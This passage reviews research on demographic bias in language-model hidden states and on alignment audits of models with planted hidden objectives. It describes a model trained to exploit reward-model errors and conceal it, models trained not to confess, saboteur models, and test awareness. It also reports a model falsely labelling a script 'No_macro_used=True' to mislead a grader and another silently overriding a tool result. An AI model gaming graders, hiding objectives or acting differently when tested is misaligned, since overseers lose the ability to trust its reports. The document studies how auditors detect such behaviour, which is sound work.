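Studies of newer models have found both close matches and complete mismatches between bias in hidden states and bias in outputs. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) measured both with the same prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse." They had three open models continue each prompt and sorted the continuations into female, male and neutral. A profession's bias score was its share of female continuations minus its share of male ones. They also projected the last hidden state of each prompt onto a gender direction. The professions whose hidden states leaned female were largely the ones the model wrote about as female. Diseases and months, which served as controls, showed no such pattern.

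To test whether the models used the direction, Bouchouchi and colleagues projected it out of every hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the polarization score, which measures how far apart the professions' bias scores are, from 0.44 to 0.08. They had compared the internal measurement with 200 random directions, but the main text doesn't report what happens when random directions are removed instead.

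Fine-tuning against gender bias reduced the polarization in the text about as much, but the professions remained spread along the gender direction. The stereotypes returned when a prompt asked for a description in the style of the 1950s that reflected the gender roles of the time. This is weak evidence of hidden bias, because following the instruction requires knowledge of those roles. A more ordinary request provides better evidence. When asked for bedtime stories about people in these professions, the fine-tuned model was as stereotyped as before fine-tuning.

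Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) also found a correlation of 0.55 between stereotypes in a Llama 2 chat model's embeddings and stereotypes in its output. The correlation was weaker in BERT, an older model.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found no such link for decisions. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. In one test, eight recent models were given only a person's surname and distributed 100 points among possible schools or universities for that person. In another, they scored applicants for academic places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid who had the same qualifications but different surnames.

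Seven of the eight models scored elite surnames significantly higher than common ones for association with high-status institutions. The difference was 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the surname had practically no effect on that model's decisions. In five models, the effect on decisions was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations but was the only model whose decisions favored elite names by a nominally significant, though small, margin. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20, which could easily be chance with so few models. Abdullah X measured associations through prompts rather than hidden states, so the study tests whether models act on what they associate with a name, not whether internal measurements are accurate.

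These results are compatible because the tasks gave the models different amounts of relevant information. Nothing in "My friend is a nurse" indicates the person's gender, so a model choosing a pronoun has little to use except the association between the job and gender. An application with grades and references provides other information. Internal bias therefore seems to predict behavior best when the behavior is closely tied to the association, and a loan decision is much less closely tied to it than a pronoun choice is.

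### A growing difference behind equal approval rates

In the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann, a preliminary draft from May 2026, Gemma-3-12B approved about 27% of the applications in both groups, with nearly the same confidence. But the average difference between the two groups' hidden states grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 just before the last layer.

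Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this growth as the model amplifying information about race. But hidden states also tend to get larger as each layer adds to them. According to the paper's figures, the difference was about 1% of the size of a hidden state both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks, so it grew roughly in proportion to the hidden states themselves.

In the last layer, the difference shrank to a length of about 8. Tripathy and Buckmann see this as a final safeguard that suppresses information about race, but it could also be partly a change of scale. Models rescale the final vector before computing word scores, and common software returns the last hidden state after this rescaling. Comparing the relative size of the difference before and after rescaling would help distinguish the two explanations.

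Tripathy and Buckmann then tested whether the difference could affect decisions. They added multiples of it to the hidden states of 100 pairs of applications. Before this change, the model had approved 32 White-named and 31 Black-named applicants. If the difference simply lowers the score for approval, the four possible combinations should have the following results.

| Original decision | Push | Expected result | Reported result |
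|---|---|---|---|
| White-named, approved | Toward the Black average | Many denials | Nearly all denied at the highest strength |
| Black-named, approved | Toward the White average | Few changes | Few changes |
| White-named, denied | Toward the Black average | Few changes | Few changes |
| Black-named, denied | Toward the White average | Many approvals | Few changes |

The paper's text appears to mislabel the second combination, but the result shown here follows from the paper's overall conclusion that only one direction has much effect.

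Only the last row departs from the simple account. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has learned to suppress information about race in one direction. The denied applications may instead have been further from the threshold. The model denied nearly three quarters of applications, and many of those applicants may have had such poor credit that no moderate push would have changed the outcome. Measuring how much each push changed the gap between the approval and denial scores would distinguish these explanations better than counting reversals.

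The pattern also varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B also treated the two groups equally, but steering it worked best on Black-named applications and in later layers. If the result for Gemma reflects a stereotype about Black borrowers, it is unclear why a model with similar behavior should show the opposite asymmetry. Steering did not reliably reverse Llama-3.1-8B's decisions. At the layers that responded to steering, the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of less than one half, a sign that the steering had disrupted it.

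Sparse autoencoders did not clarify what the difference represents. Tripathy and Buckmann applied them at four layers of Gemma and looked for features that varied with the applicant's group after controlling for credit score, income and the other details. The features that varied most had no recognizable connection to race. The researchers suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small. The difference could also mostly reflect other properties of the names.

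### How large the pushes were

Tripathy and Buckmann's smallest push was five times the natural difference, and their largest was forty times. The model's response to the largest push reveals little about how it processes ordinary applicants.

The sample of 32 approved applications is a smaller problem. If all 32 became denials, the true reversal rate would very likely be at least about 90%. The sample works less well for comparing vectors that each reversed only some of the decisions, because each application changes the rate by about three percentage points.

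The placebo test, which used names from a single racial group, should be interpreted more cautiously. The placebo vectors were shorter than the race vector, and the paper does not report scaling them to match. Without scaling, the same multiplier would change the hidden states less, which alone might explain why the placebo vectors reversed fewer decisions.

The placebo vector's short length is some evidence that the race vector captures more than random variation between names. But if both names in a placebo pair came at random from the same list, their differences would mostly cancel out over many pairs, even if each name had a strong effect. A better placebo would split the 30 names into two fixed groups, each with the same mix of Black-associated and White-associated names, and scale the difference between the groups' averages to the length of the race vector.

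A similar problem affects the test of the late layers. Adding difference vectors from the late layers back at those same layers had little effect on decisions. To test whether these vectors contained anything relevant, Tripathy and Buckmann added the ones from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24 instead. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at a multiplier of ten, while layer 24's own vector needed a much higher multiplier. They conclude that the late layers contain a strong signal about race that the model has learned to ignore.

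The paper does not report matching the vectors' lengths here either. The difference vector is much longer at layer 46 than at layer 24, so ten times the late vector may be a larger push than forty times the early one. The experiment shows that the middle layers respond to the late vector's direction, but not that the signal became more relevant to the decision as it passed through the layers. The late layers may also be insensitive to steering because the model has largely settled the decision by then, in which case their insensitivity would not show that the model had learned to ignore race.

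The opposite pushes partly control for size. Pushing approved Black-named applications toward the White average used a vector of the same length and apparently caused few denials, so a push of that size is not enough by itself to cause many denials. But that push may also have raised the approval score, offsetting any damage it did. Random vectors of the same length would be a cleaner test.

### A risk, or a bias in use

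Even with perfect controls, these experiments would show only that information about the applicant's group can affect decisions when amplified. The best evidence on whether it affects them in ordinary use, without amplification, is the comparison of approval rates, because changing the name also changes everything the model computes from it. If the model used race heavily against one group in these applications, the approval rates should have differed. The model could still use race and produce equal rates, for example if two influences cancelled out. Detecting this would require removing one influence at its normal strength, and Tripathy and Buckmann report no such experiment.

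Their concern applies even if the model currently treats both groups equally. A lender may rewrite the prompt, fine-tune the model or install an update, and an attacker may do these things deliberately. If equal treatment depends on later layers ignoring information about race, any of these changes could undo it, and a lender relying on the original test results could miss the problem. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that adversarial prompts and a small amount of fine-tuning could each make the model treat the two groups unequally.

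This is a reasonable argument for testing a model again whenever its use changes. It is weaker evidence that the model was biased all along, because a model only has to recognize names for someone to train it to discriminate by name. To measure what the model's existing associations between names and race contribute, researchers could try to make it discriminate by a socially meaningless feature, such as whether a surname has an even number of letters. If that took much more effort than making it discriminate by race, the associations would be part of the vulnerability.

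*Silenced Biases* also argues that safety training conceals unfair preferences. Its benchmark uses steering to reduce refusals, then looks for bias in the models' answers to questions about social groups that they would otherwise decline. These answers can reveal biases that refusals hide, but a user who normally gets a refusal never sees them.

Experiments without steering provide stronger evidence that a passed test can give false reassurance. Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps close to zero with a simple prompt, but the gaps appeared when they added ordinary details about the employer. The fine-tuned model of Bouchouchi and colleagues looked much less biased on short completions but not in stories. In both cases, a change that a normal user might make exposed the bias.

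Tripathy and Buckmann propose that auditors examine hidden states alongside decisions, and suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that inserting group differences into those states doesn't systematically change outcomes. Such a rule would need to limit how strong or weak the insertion can be. Otherwise, a model could fail because the test damaged its computation, or a vendor could pass by choosing a weak insertion.

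### More bias where race is missing

In word association tests, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that models with less hidden information about race behaved less fairly, which suggests that such information is not a reliable sign of bias. Their paper, *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned versions, which had further training to be helpful and safe.

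In response to the explicit prompts, the model stated how far it agreed with a statement linking "black" or "white" to something negative, such as guilt or weapons. In response to the implicit prompts, it paired the words itself, for example by assigning "black" and "white" to "wallet" and "revolver." A model without a preference would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on the explicit prompts but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit ones. The rate was 38.5% when the prompts used names associated with Black and White people instead of the words "black" and "white". When the prompt made clear that these words referred to colors, the rate was 93.6%, close to the 91.4% without clarification. This suggests that the aligned model treated the ambiguous words as colors.

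Sun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter models. They took the hidden states of "black" and "white" from the association prompts and inserted them into a question asking whether an unnamed word refers to race or color. They then measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}.$$

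A positive score means the hidden state pushed the answer toward color. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ambiguous prompts, 0.189 when the words clearly meant colors, and −0.345 when names indicated race. The base model scored −0.022 on the ambiguous prompts, so it leaned toward neither color nor race. Sun and colleagues propose that alignment taught the model to avoid racial stereotypes when it recognizes race, but also made it less likely to recognize race in ambiguous text.

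They tested this by making race more prominent. Replacing the hidden states of the two words with states from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the aligned 8B model's implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, with the largest effect in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model to read the words as racial terms reduced implicit bias to 42.4%. The fine-tuning also reduced bias on the explicit prompts and on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark that Pearman and colleagues used.

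The interventions support the idea that the racial reading lowers this kind of bias, but the explanation about safeguards is less well supported. The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, where race should have been easier to recognize, so its safeguards worked poorly even there. The main text also reports no control that inserted hidden states from an unrelated phrase, which would show how much of the reduction came merely from disturbing the hidden states of the two words.

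If a model in this test reads "black" as a color, it may pair the word with "guilty" because of the color's associations in English rather than a belief about people. Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but the experiment doesn't show that such a model would treat Black applicants worse. Names, which are what an application would contain, produced much less bias.

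The result seems to conflict with that of Karvonen and Marks, who made hiring decisions more equal by neutralizing race in the hidden states. Race information may play a different role in each task. In hiring, it probably contributed to the gap, so neutralizing it helped. In the word association test, the preference could come from the colors, and recognizing race could lead the model to override it. An auditor who measured only how strongly a model represents race could not tell which case applied.

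*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models that accept images internally represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female. When a picture left the person's gender unclear and the models had to choose, some or most of them answered "male" for these occupations, the opposite of what the internal measurement would have predicted. The paper treats this as hidden bias that training has masked, but the answers themselves had a male default.

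### Steering within the model's own range

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, designed an audit that limits how far it steers a model's hidden states. They collect texts that vary in how strongly they suggest a concept, such as gender, and use them to find a direction for that concept in the hidden states, giving more weight to texts that the model associates strongly with one side. In the audit, they remove explicit mentions of gender from each application, move the model's hidden states for it to a neutral point along the direction, and then steer toward either side.

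The strength of the steering, $\lambda$, runs from −1 to 1. To set the scale, Cyberey and colleagues compare two quantities on a separate set of texts: the position $\rho$ of the hidden state along the direction, and a score $s$ for how much more probable the model considers one gender than the other. The length of the steering vector is

$$k = \left|\frac{\rho^{+} - \rho^{-}}{s^{+} - s^{-}}\right|,$$

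where the plus signs mark high values among texts that the model considers feminine, and the minus signs mark low values among those it considers masculine. A push of $\lambda = 1$ is therefore roughly as strong as the gender signal in a clearly feminine text. The bias score is the slope of a line fitted to the model's decisions as $\lambda$ changes, so the total swing between the two ends is about twice the score.

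They compared this audit with ordinary input tests on four tasks. For university admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models. For credit scoring, steering often found more bias. The table gives the change in the average probability of a "bad risk" rating, in percentage points. Negative figures mean men did worse.

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Names almost exclusive to one sex | Names at least 90% one sex |
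|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

Changing the stated gender made Llama look almost unbiased and suggested that Fin-Llama3, a finance model, favored men. To check the steering results, Cyberey and colleagues removed the stated gender and added first names to the applications. With the most strongly gendered names, Llama's gap came close to the steering score, and Fin-Llama3 favored women, as steering had indicated. This is valuable evidence because steering pointed to a gap that then appeared with ordinary inputs.

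The confirmation is only partial. Including names that are only 90% male or female shrank the gap for Llama from 4.26 to 1.26 points. Names that parents almost never give to the other sex may also be rarer, or more typical of certain ethnic groups, so gender may not explain the whole difference. A name also had six times the effect of stating the applicant's gender outright, which is odd. Perhaps safety training made the model more careful with explicit mentions of gender, but the experiment doesn't test that.

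The fourth task was a simulated trial in which the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said. The input test compared sentences in African American Language with equivalents in mainstream English. A second version of the test stated the defendant's race. For steering, the researchers derived one race vector from dialect and another from texts about racial identity. The figures are in percentage points, and positive figures mean a higher conviction rate for Black defendants.

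| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering with dialect vector | Steering with identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasize that the two steering vectors agree on the direction of the bias for every model, while the input tests vary widely. Steering is therefore more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, the opposite of what steering indicated. This task had no test with names to show which result better predicts ordinary behavior. For Saul-7B, a legal model, the two steering scores also differed by a factor of four, possibly because the vectors came from different layers.

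The audit answers much of the objection to forty-fold steering. It keeps the steering within a range that the model produced on real text, and the small scores on admissions and medicine show that steering does not produce a large bias everywhere. Steering also hardly changed how much the credit decisions depended on other details, such as credit history or length of employment. Inserting names changed this more.

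But the range comes from texts chosen because they express gender or race strongly, and a loan application may express them much more weakly. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may not suit the applications in an actual audit. They measured where names fall along the gender direction only in a prompt that asked about each name's gender, which makes gender far more prominent than a list of financial details does. Measuring the same positions in complete loan applications would show the range of $\lambda$ values that real applications produce, and an auditor could then count only the changes in decisions within that range.

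## Audits of models with planted flaws and of models awaiting release

A steering audit like that of Cyberey and colleagues tests a model for a bias that the auditor has chosen in advance. In an alignment audit, the auditor starts without knowing whether anything is wrong with the model. To learn which tools help, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it. Anthropic has also used some of these tools on models awaiting release. Nobody knows beforehand what flaws those models have, if any, so each finding needs support from a second, independent method.

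### A model that exploits its graders

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed errors in this scoring and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its first training stage included documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

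An auditor who notices chocolate in every recipe has found only a symptom. To win the game, the auditor must discover the root cause, that the model has learned about these supposed errors and is exploiting them.

Three of the four human teams that played the original game found the hidden objective. People can't play twice because they know the answer afterward, so later studies used AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 report by Bricken and colleagues, describes an agent that found the objective 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These figures may be too optimistic because the researchers developed the agent on the same model they tested it on.

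The agents relied heavily on searching the training data and on a sparse autoencoder, but the autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that such an autoencoder may just be a complicated way to search for incriminating text. If so, it would be little help with a flaw that came from very rare documents or from no particular documents.

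### Finding the cause without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text only. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original game. The agent could prompt the model in every run, and in some runs it could also use one of the autoencoders or search the training data.

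| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the natural-language autoencoder | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| First stage only | No gain, because searching already worked well | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the verbalizer on the hidden states of the response. Some of the descriptions called the behavior an instance of "known reward model biases." The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea that connects the 52 preferences. The natural-language autoencoder mainly helped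 the agents link a behavior they had already noticed to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors they found.

Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with all the data assumed that the flaw came from later training and looked mostly there. Those with only the first-stage data searched for terms such as "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

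The result also depended on the choice of layer. The successful autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often included specific preferences but never reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that later layer for their general evaluations of the method, so an auditor who followed their usual practice would have missed the root cause. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier study showing which layer to use and might have to train several autoencoders.

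The source of the phrase "known reward model biases" is also uncertain. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contained information about the Oxford study. It could have decoded "chocolate" from a hidden state and added the rest from its own weights. The audit would still succeed, since the study was part of the model's training, but the description would not show that the model had represented the study while writing the recipe. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this explanation, because a verbalizer applied there should have had the same information in its weights.

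The success rates are not comparable with the earlier 13% because the auditing agent was different and the researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They tuned the rules on 22 reports that two of the researchers had graded by hand, then used the same rules for all the runs.

### What the Jacobian lens showed

The Jacobian lens provides separate evidence that the model represents its hidden objective. It applies a fixed matrix at each layer, so it cannot draw its own inferences as a verbalizer could. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the lens at the start of the model's responses to ordinary prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?" and a request for a banana bread recipe. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25. They never appeared for a version without the planted objective,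 and the older logit lens did not show them for the flawed model.

The researchers counted these two words because they already knew the answer. In the lists, the words appeared among more common ones such as "assistant," "chat" and "bot," and an auditor without the answer might not have noticed them. A comparison with the unflawed version would make them stand out, but an auditor of a real model may not have an unflawed version.

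In a second test of a planted flaw, the researchers applied the lens to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, forced its response to begin with "I" and read the hidden states at that word. The lens showed words such as "fake," "secretly" and "trick," which almost never appeared for the original model. But the signal was already strong in a version trained only on documents describing such cheating, before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat on actual tasks. The words therefore indicate that the concept of cheating is active, but they do not establish that the model intends to cheat on the request.

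An auditor can find some of the 52 preferences without reading hidden states. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's output scores before and after fine-tuning and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. For the model from Marks and colleagues, the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin," a programming language that appears in one of the preferences. When the reference text was in Spanish, the list included words for colors, which matched a preference that was described in the model's training text but that the model had not been trained to exploit. The method requires output scores from both versions, which an outside auditor often can't get.

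### Fifty-six models that don't confess

A tool may work on one planted flaw and fail on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in specific contexts.

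The researchers taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it. At first, many of the models admitted to the behavior when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents did so for about half the test prompts. The researchers therefore added one of two kinds of concealment training. The milder kind gave the models examples of answers that reveal nothing. The stronger kind also penalized confessions and reduced them to about 1% or 2% of responses.

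An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting up to ten guesses each time. With conversation alone, a guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how that rate changed when the agent also had one of five white-box tools, which read or alter hidden states. The figures are averages over the five tools.

| How the model learned the behavior | Concealment training | Change with white-box tools |
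|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit and made results slightly worse on those whose behavior was best hidden. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model. Activation oracles and one kind of steering worked best. Another kind of steering, meant to make the models' answers more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models' answers often described faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those.

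The most successful tools did not read hidden states. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and gave the agent all the responses together. In one version, the model under audit continued raw text with no chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. In another, it wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and the rate was 53.2%. This method exposed a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how it treated employees of different AI companies. None of the white-box tools helped with that behavior.

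White-box tools helped in some individual cases. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with a tool based on prompts alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. When the agent audited a model that cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the expected results, the sparse autoencoder's output pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating. The benchmark therefore measures how well this particular agent, the small model Haiku 4.5, uses each tool. A stronger agent might benefit more from the same evidence, though it might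 also need the tools less.

### A planted demographic bias

None of the 14 behaviors in *AuditBench* is a bias based on race, gender or age. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on models trained to assume that the user is a man or a woman, but this assumption is planted knowledge rather than a biased decision. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) reports a test with planted demographic biases in decisions.

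The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Some models favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some favored aggressive treatment for young patients, and some favored low doses for Asian patients. To confirm that a bias depended on the patient's group, the researchers compared each model's answers to questions that mentioned the group with its answers to versions that did not. For the age and race biases, a model had to give the biased answer at least 60% of the time when the group was mentioned and at most 30% of the time when it was not. The standard for gender was stricter. Across the three biases, 163 models passed.

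The researchers trained the models only on which answer to choose, not to conceal the bias or to write a particular kind of reasoning, so the models' written reasoning about biased answers came from habits they already had. The reasoning used the patient's ethnicity in 79% of the race models' biased answers, gender in 44% of the gender models', and age in 9% of the age models'. By the 30% threshold of Arcuschin and colleagues, only the age bias was unverbalized.

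The auditor, an agent based on Gemma 4 31B, was told that it was examining a medical model that might be biased. It started with ten of the model's answers, including three in which the bias could show, and could then ask its own questions. The researchers matched the biased and ordinary examples for accuracy, so the agent couldn't find the bias just by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. In some runs, the agent could also use the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder or honesty steering. A language model scored the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5.

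All three tools improved the scores for the race bias, which the agent found most easily without them. The agent first concluded only that one model's answers were clinically unsound. After the lens showed "ethnicity" near "minimal" and "smaller," the agent correctly reported that the model gave Asian patients low doses.

The tools did not help with the age bias, and steering lowered the average score for that bias by 0.21 points. In one case, the steered model invented a lithium prescription, and the agent then spent much of its effort on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium. The agent never tested the effect of the patient's age, although without steering it had at least noticed the model's preference for aggressive treatment.

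White-box tools therefore helped most with the bias that the models' reasoning usually mentioned, and did not help with the one it usually left out. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether these tools find unstated demographic bias, and it is discouraging. But it comes from one small model and one auditing agent, and the agent stopped early, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had no white-box tools. The study did not include natural-language autoencoders. The three biases also differ in ways other than how often the reasoning mentions them. For example, a preference for aggressive treatment may be harder to recognize as a bias than a low dose for one ethnic group.

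A paired test like that of Arcuschin and colleagues should easily detect the age bias, because changing the patient's age shifts the answers by at least 30 percentage points. But someone has to think of varying the age, so a tool that suggested age as a possible source of bias would be useful even if it couldn't prove the bias.

Wang and colleagues also found that the way researchers plant a flaw can affect how well the tools work. Among the race models, the lens showed more relevant words in those that kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among the gender models, it showed fewer in those that kept more of their general chat quality (correlation −0.40). An auditing tool's success on planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to its success on flaws that arise in ordinary training, and these results don't show whether it would overstate or understate that success.

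### Three findings from pre-release audits

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's pre-release auditing methods on models with planted flaws (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so the test provides little evidence about whether such an audit would find a hidden flaw.

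In the audits of real models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders mainly to form hypotheses, which they then checked in other ways. Some of those checks were much stronger than others.

**Replies in the wrong language.** Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the message mentioned vodka, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne." In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language of the reply long before it began and almost never named other foreign languages.

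This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong support because the examples exist independently of anything the verbalizer wrote. Retraining the model without them would test whether they caused the behavior.

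In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer.

To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92 when the model wrote its answer. This supports the account of where the number came from and doesn't depend on the verbalizer's wording. The graph still gives only an estimate, and deleting the stored answer to see whether the model switches to 492 would be a more direct test.

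These findings don't settle whether the model meant to deceive the user. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to mislead anyone, but the attribution graph doesn't test this. In a similar case, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result had come back. The word more likely reflected the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private, but an auditor could easily take it as a sign of a plan to deceive.

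**A false label for a grader.** Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a training task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. The model's own text didn't mention a grader or any attempt to mislead one.

The evidence for this motive is much weaker. Anyone who reads the script can see that the label is false, so the verbalizer adds only an explanation of why the model wrote it. The researchers offer the odd-number experiment as a check on this kind of reasoning about graders. In that experiment, editing "reward" to "penalty" in a description changed Opus 4.6's answers. This shows that a description of a reward can correspond to something that affects behavior, but the experiment used a different model and a toy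 task, so it doesn't test why Mythos Preview wrote the label. A closer test would be to tell Mythos Preview that nobody will grade the script and see whether it still adds the false label.

### Measuring awareness of a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Some models write that they suspect a test, but others might suspect one without writing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this unverbalized awareness in Opus 4.6, but they had no ground truth because nobody can directly observe what the model believes.

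For each conversation, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the hidden state at each one. A language model then checked whether any description referred to a test or benchmark. If even one did, the conversation counted as showing awareness. Two of the researchers labeled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this grader 97% of the time.

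They then changed three things that ought to affect how strongly the model suspects a test:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Anthropic gives a rate of under 1% for ordinary conversations on its website. Among 50 internal coding sessions, the measure flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.
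- **Steering.** The researchers built a direction from a prompt that announced a test and a similar prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

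The consistent pattern is good evidence that the measure tracks something related to awareness, but each comparison has a weakness. Tests and ordinary conversations differ in many ways, and the verbalizer is a copy of Claude that can identify typical benchmark questions. It might recognize one from the hidden state even if the model under study had not concluded that it was being tested. The realism edits have the same problem because they remove clues that the verbalizer could recognize. Steering avoids this problem, but it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect a signal the researchers added.

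A model can also recognize the style of a benchmark without suspecting a test. One description that counted as awareness said only that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the hardest part of designing the grader was separating awareness from descriptions of a task's format.

### Why the percentages are relative

A result of 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% sure it was in a test, or that it suspected a test in 26% of cases. The figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description has a chance $q$ of mentioning a test, independently of the others, the chance of flagging a conversation with $n$ descriptions is

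$$P(\text{flag}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of being a false positive, using 50 descriptions per conversation would flag about 5% of conversations. Under the same simple assumptions, a measure that flags 26% of conversations with 50 tokens would flag about 6% with 10 tokens and 70% with 200. Descriptions of neighboring tokens are not independent, so the actual figures would differ, but the share flagged would still depend on the number of tokens used.

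The measure can also miss awareness that the model openly states. In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion of a test more often than the measure detected any awareness. The 50 random tokens were a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long and often missed the relevant passage. But even the descriptions taken right next to such a passage did not mention a test.

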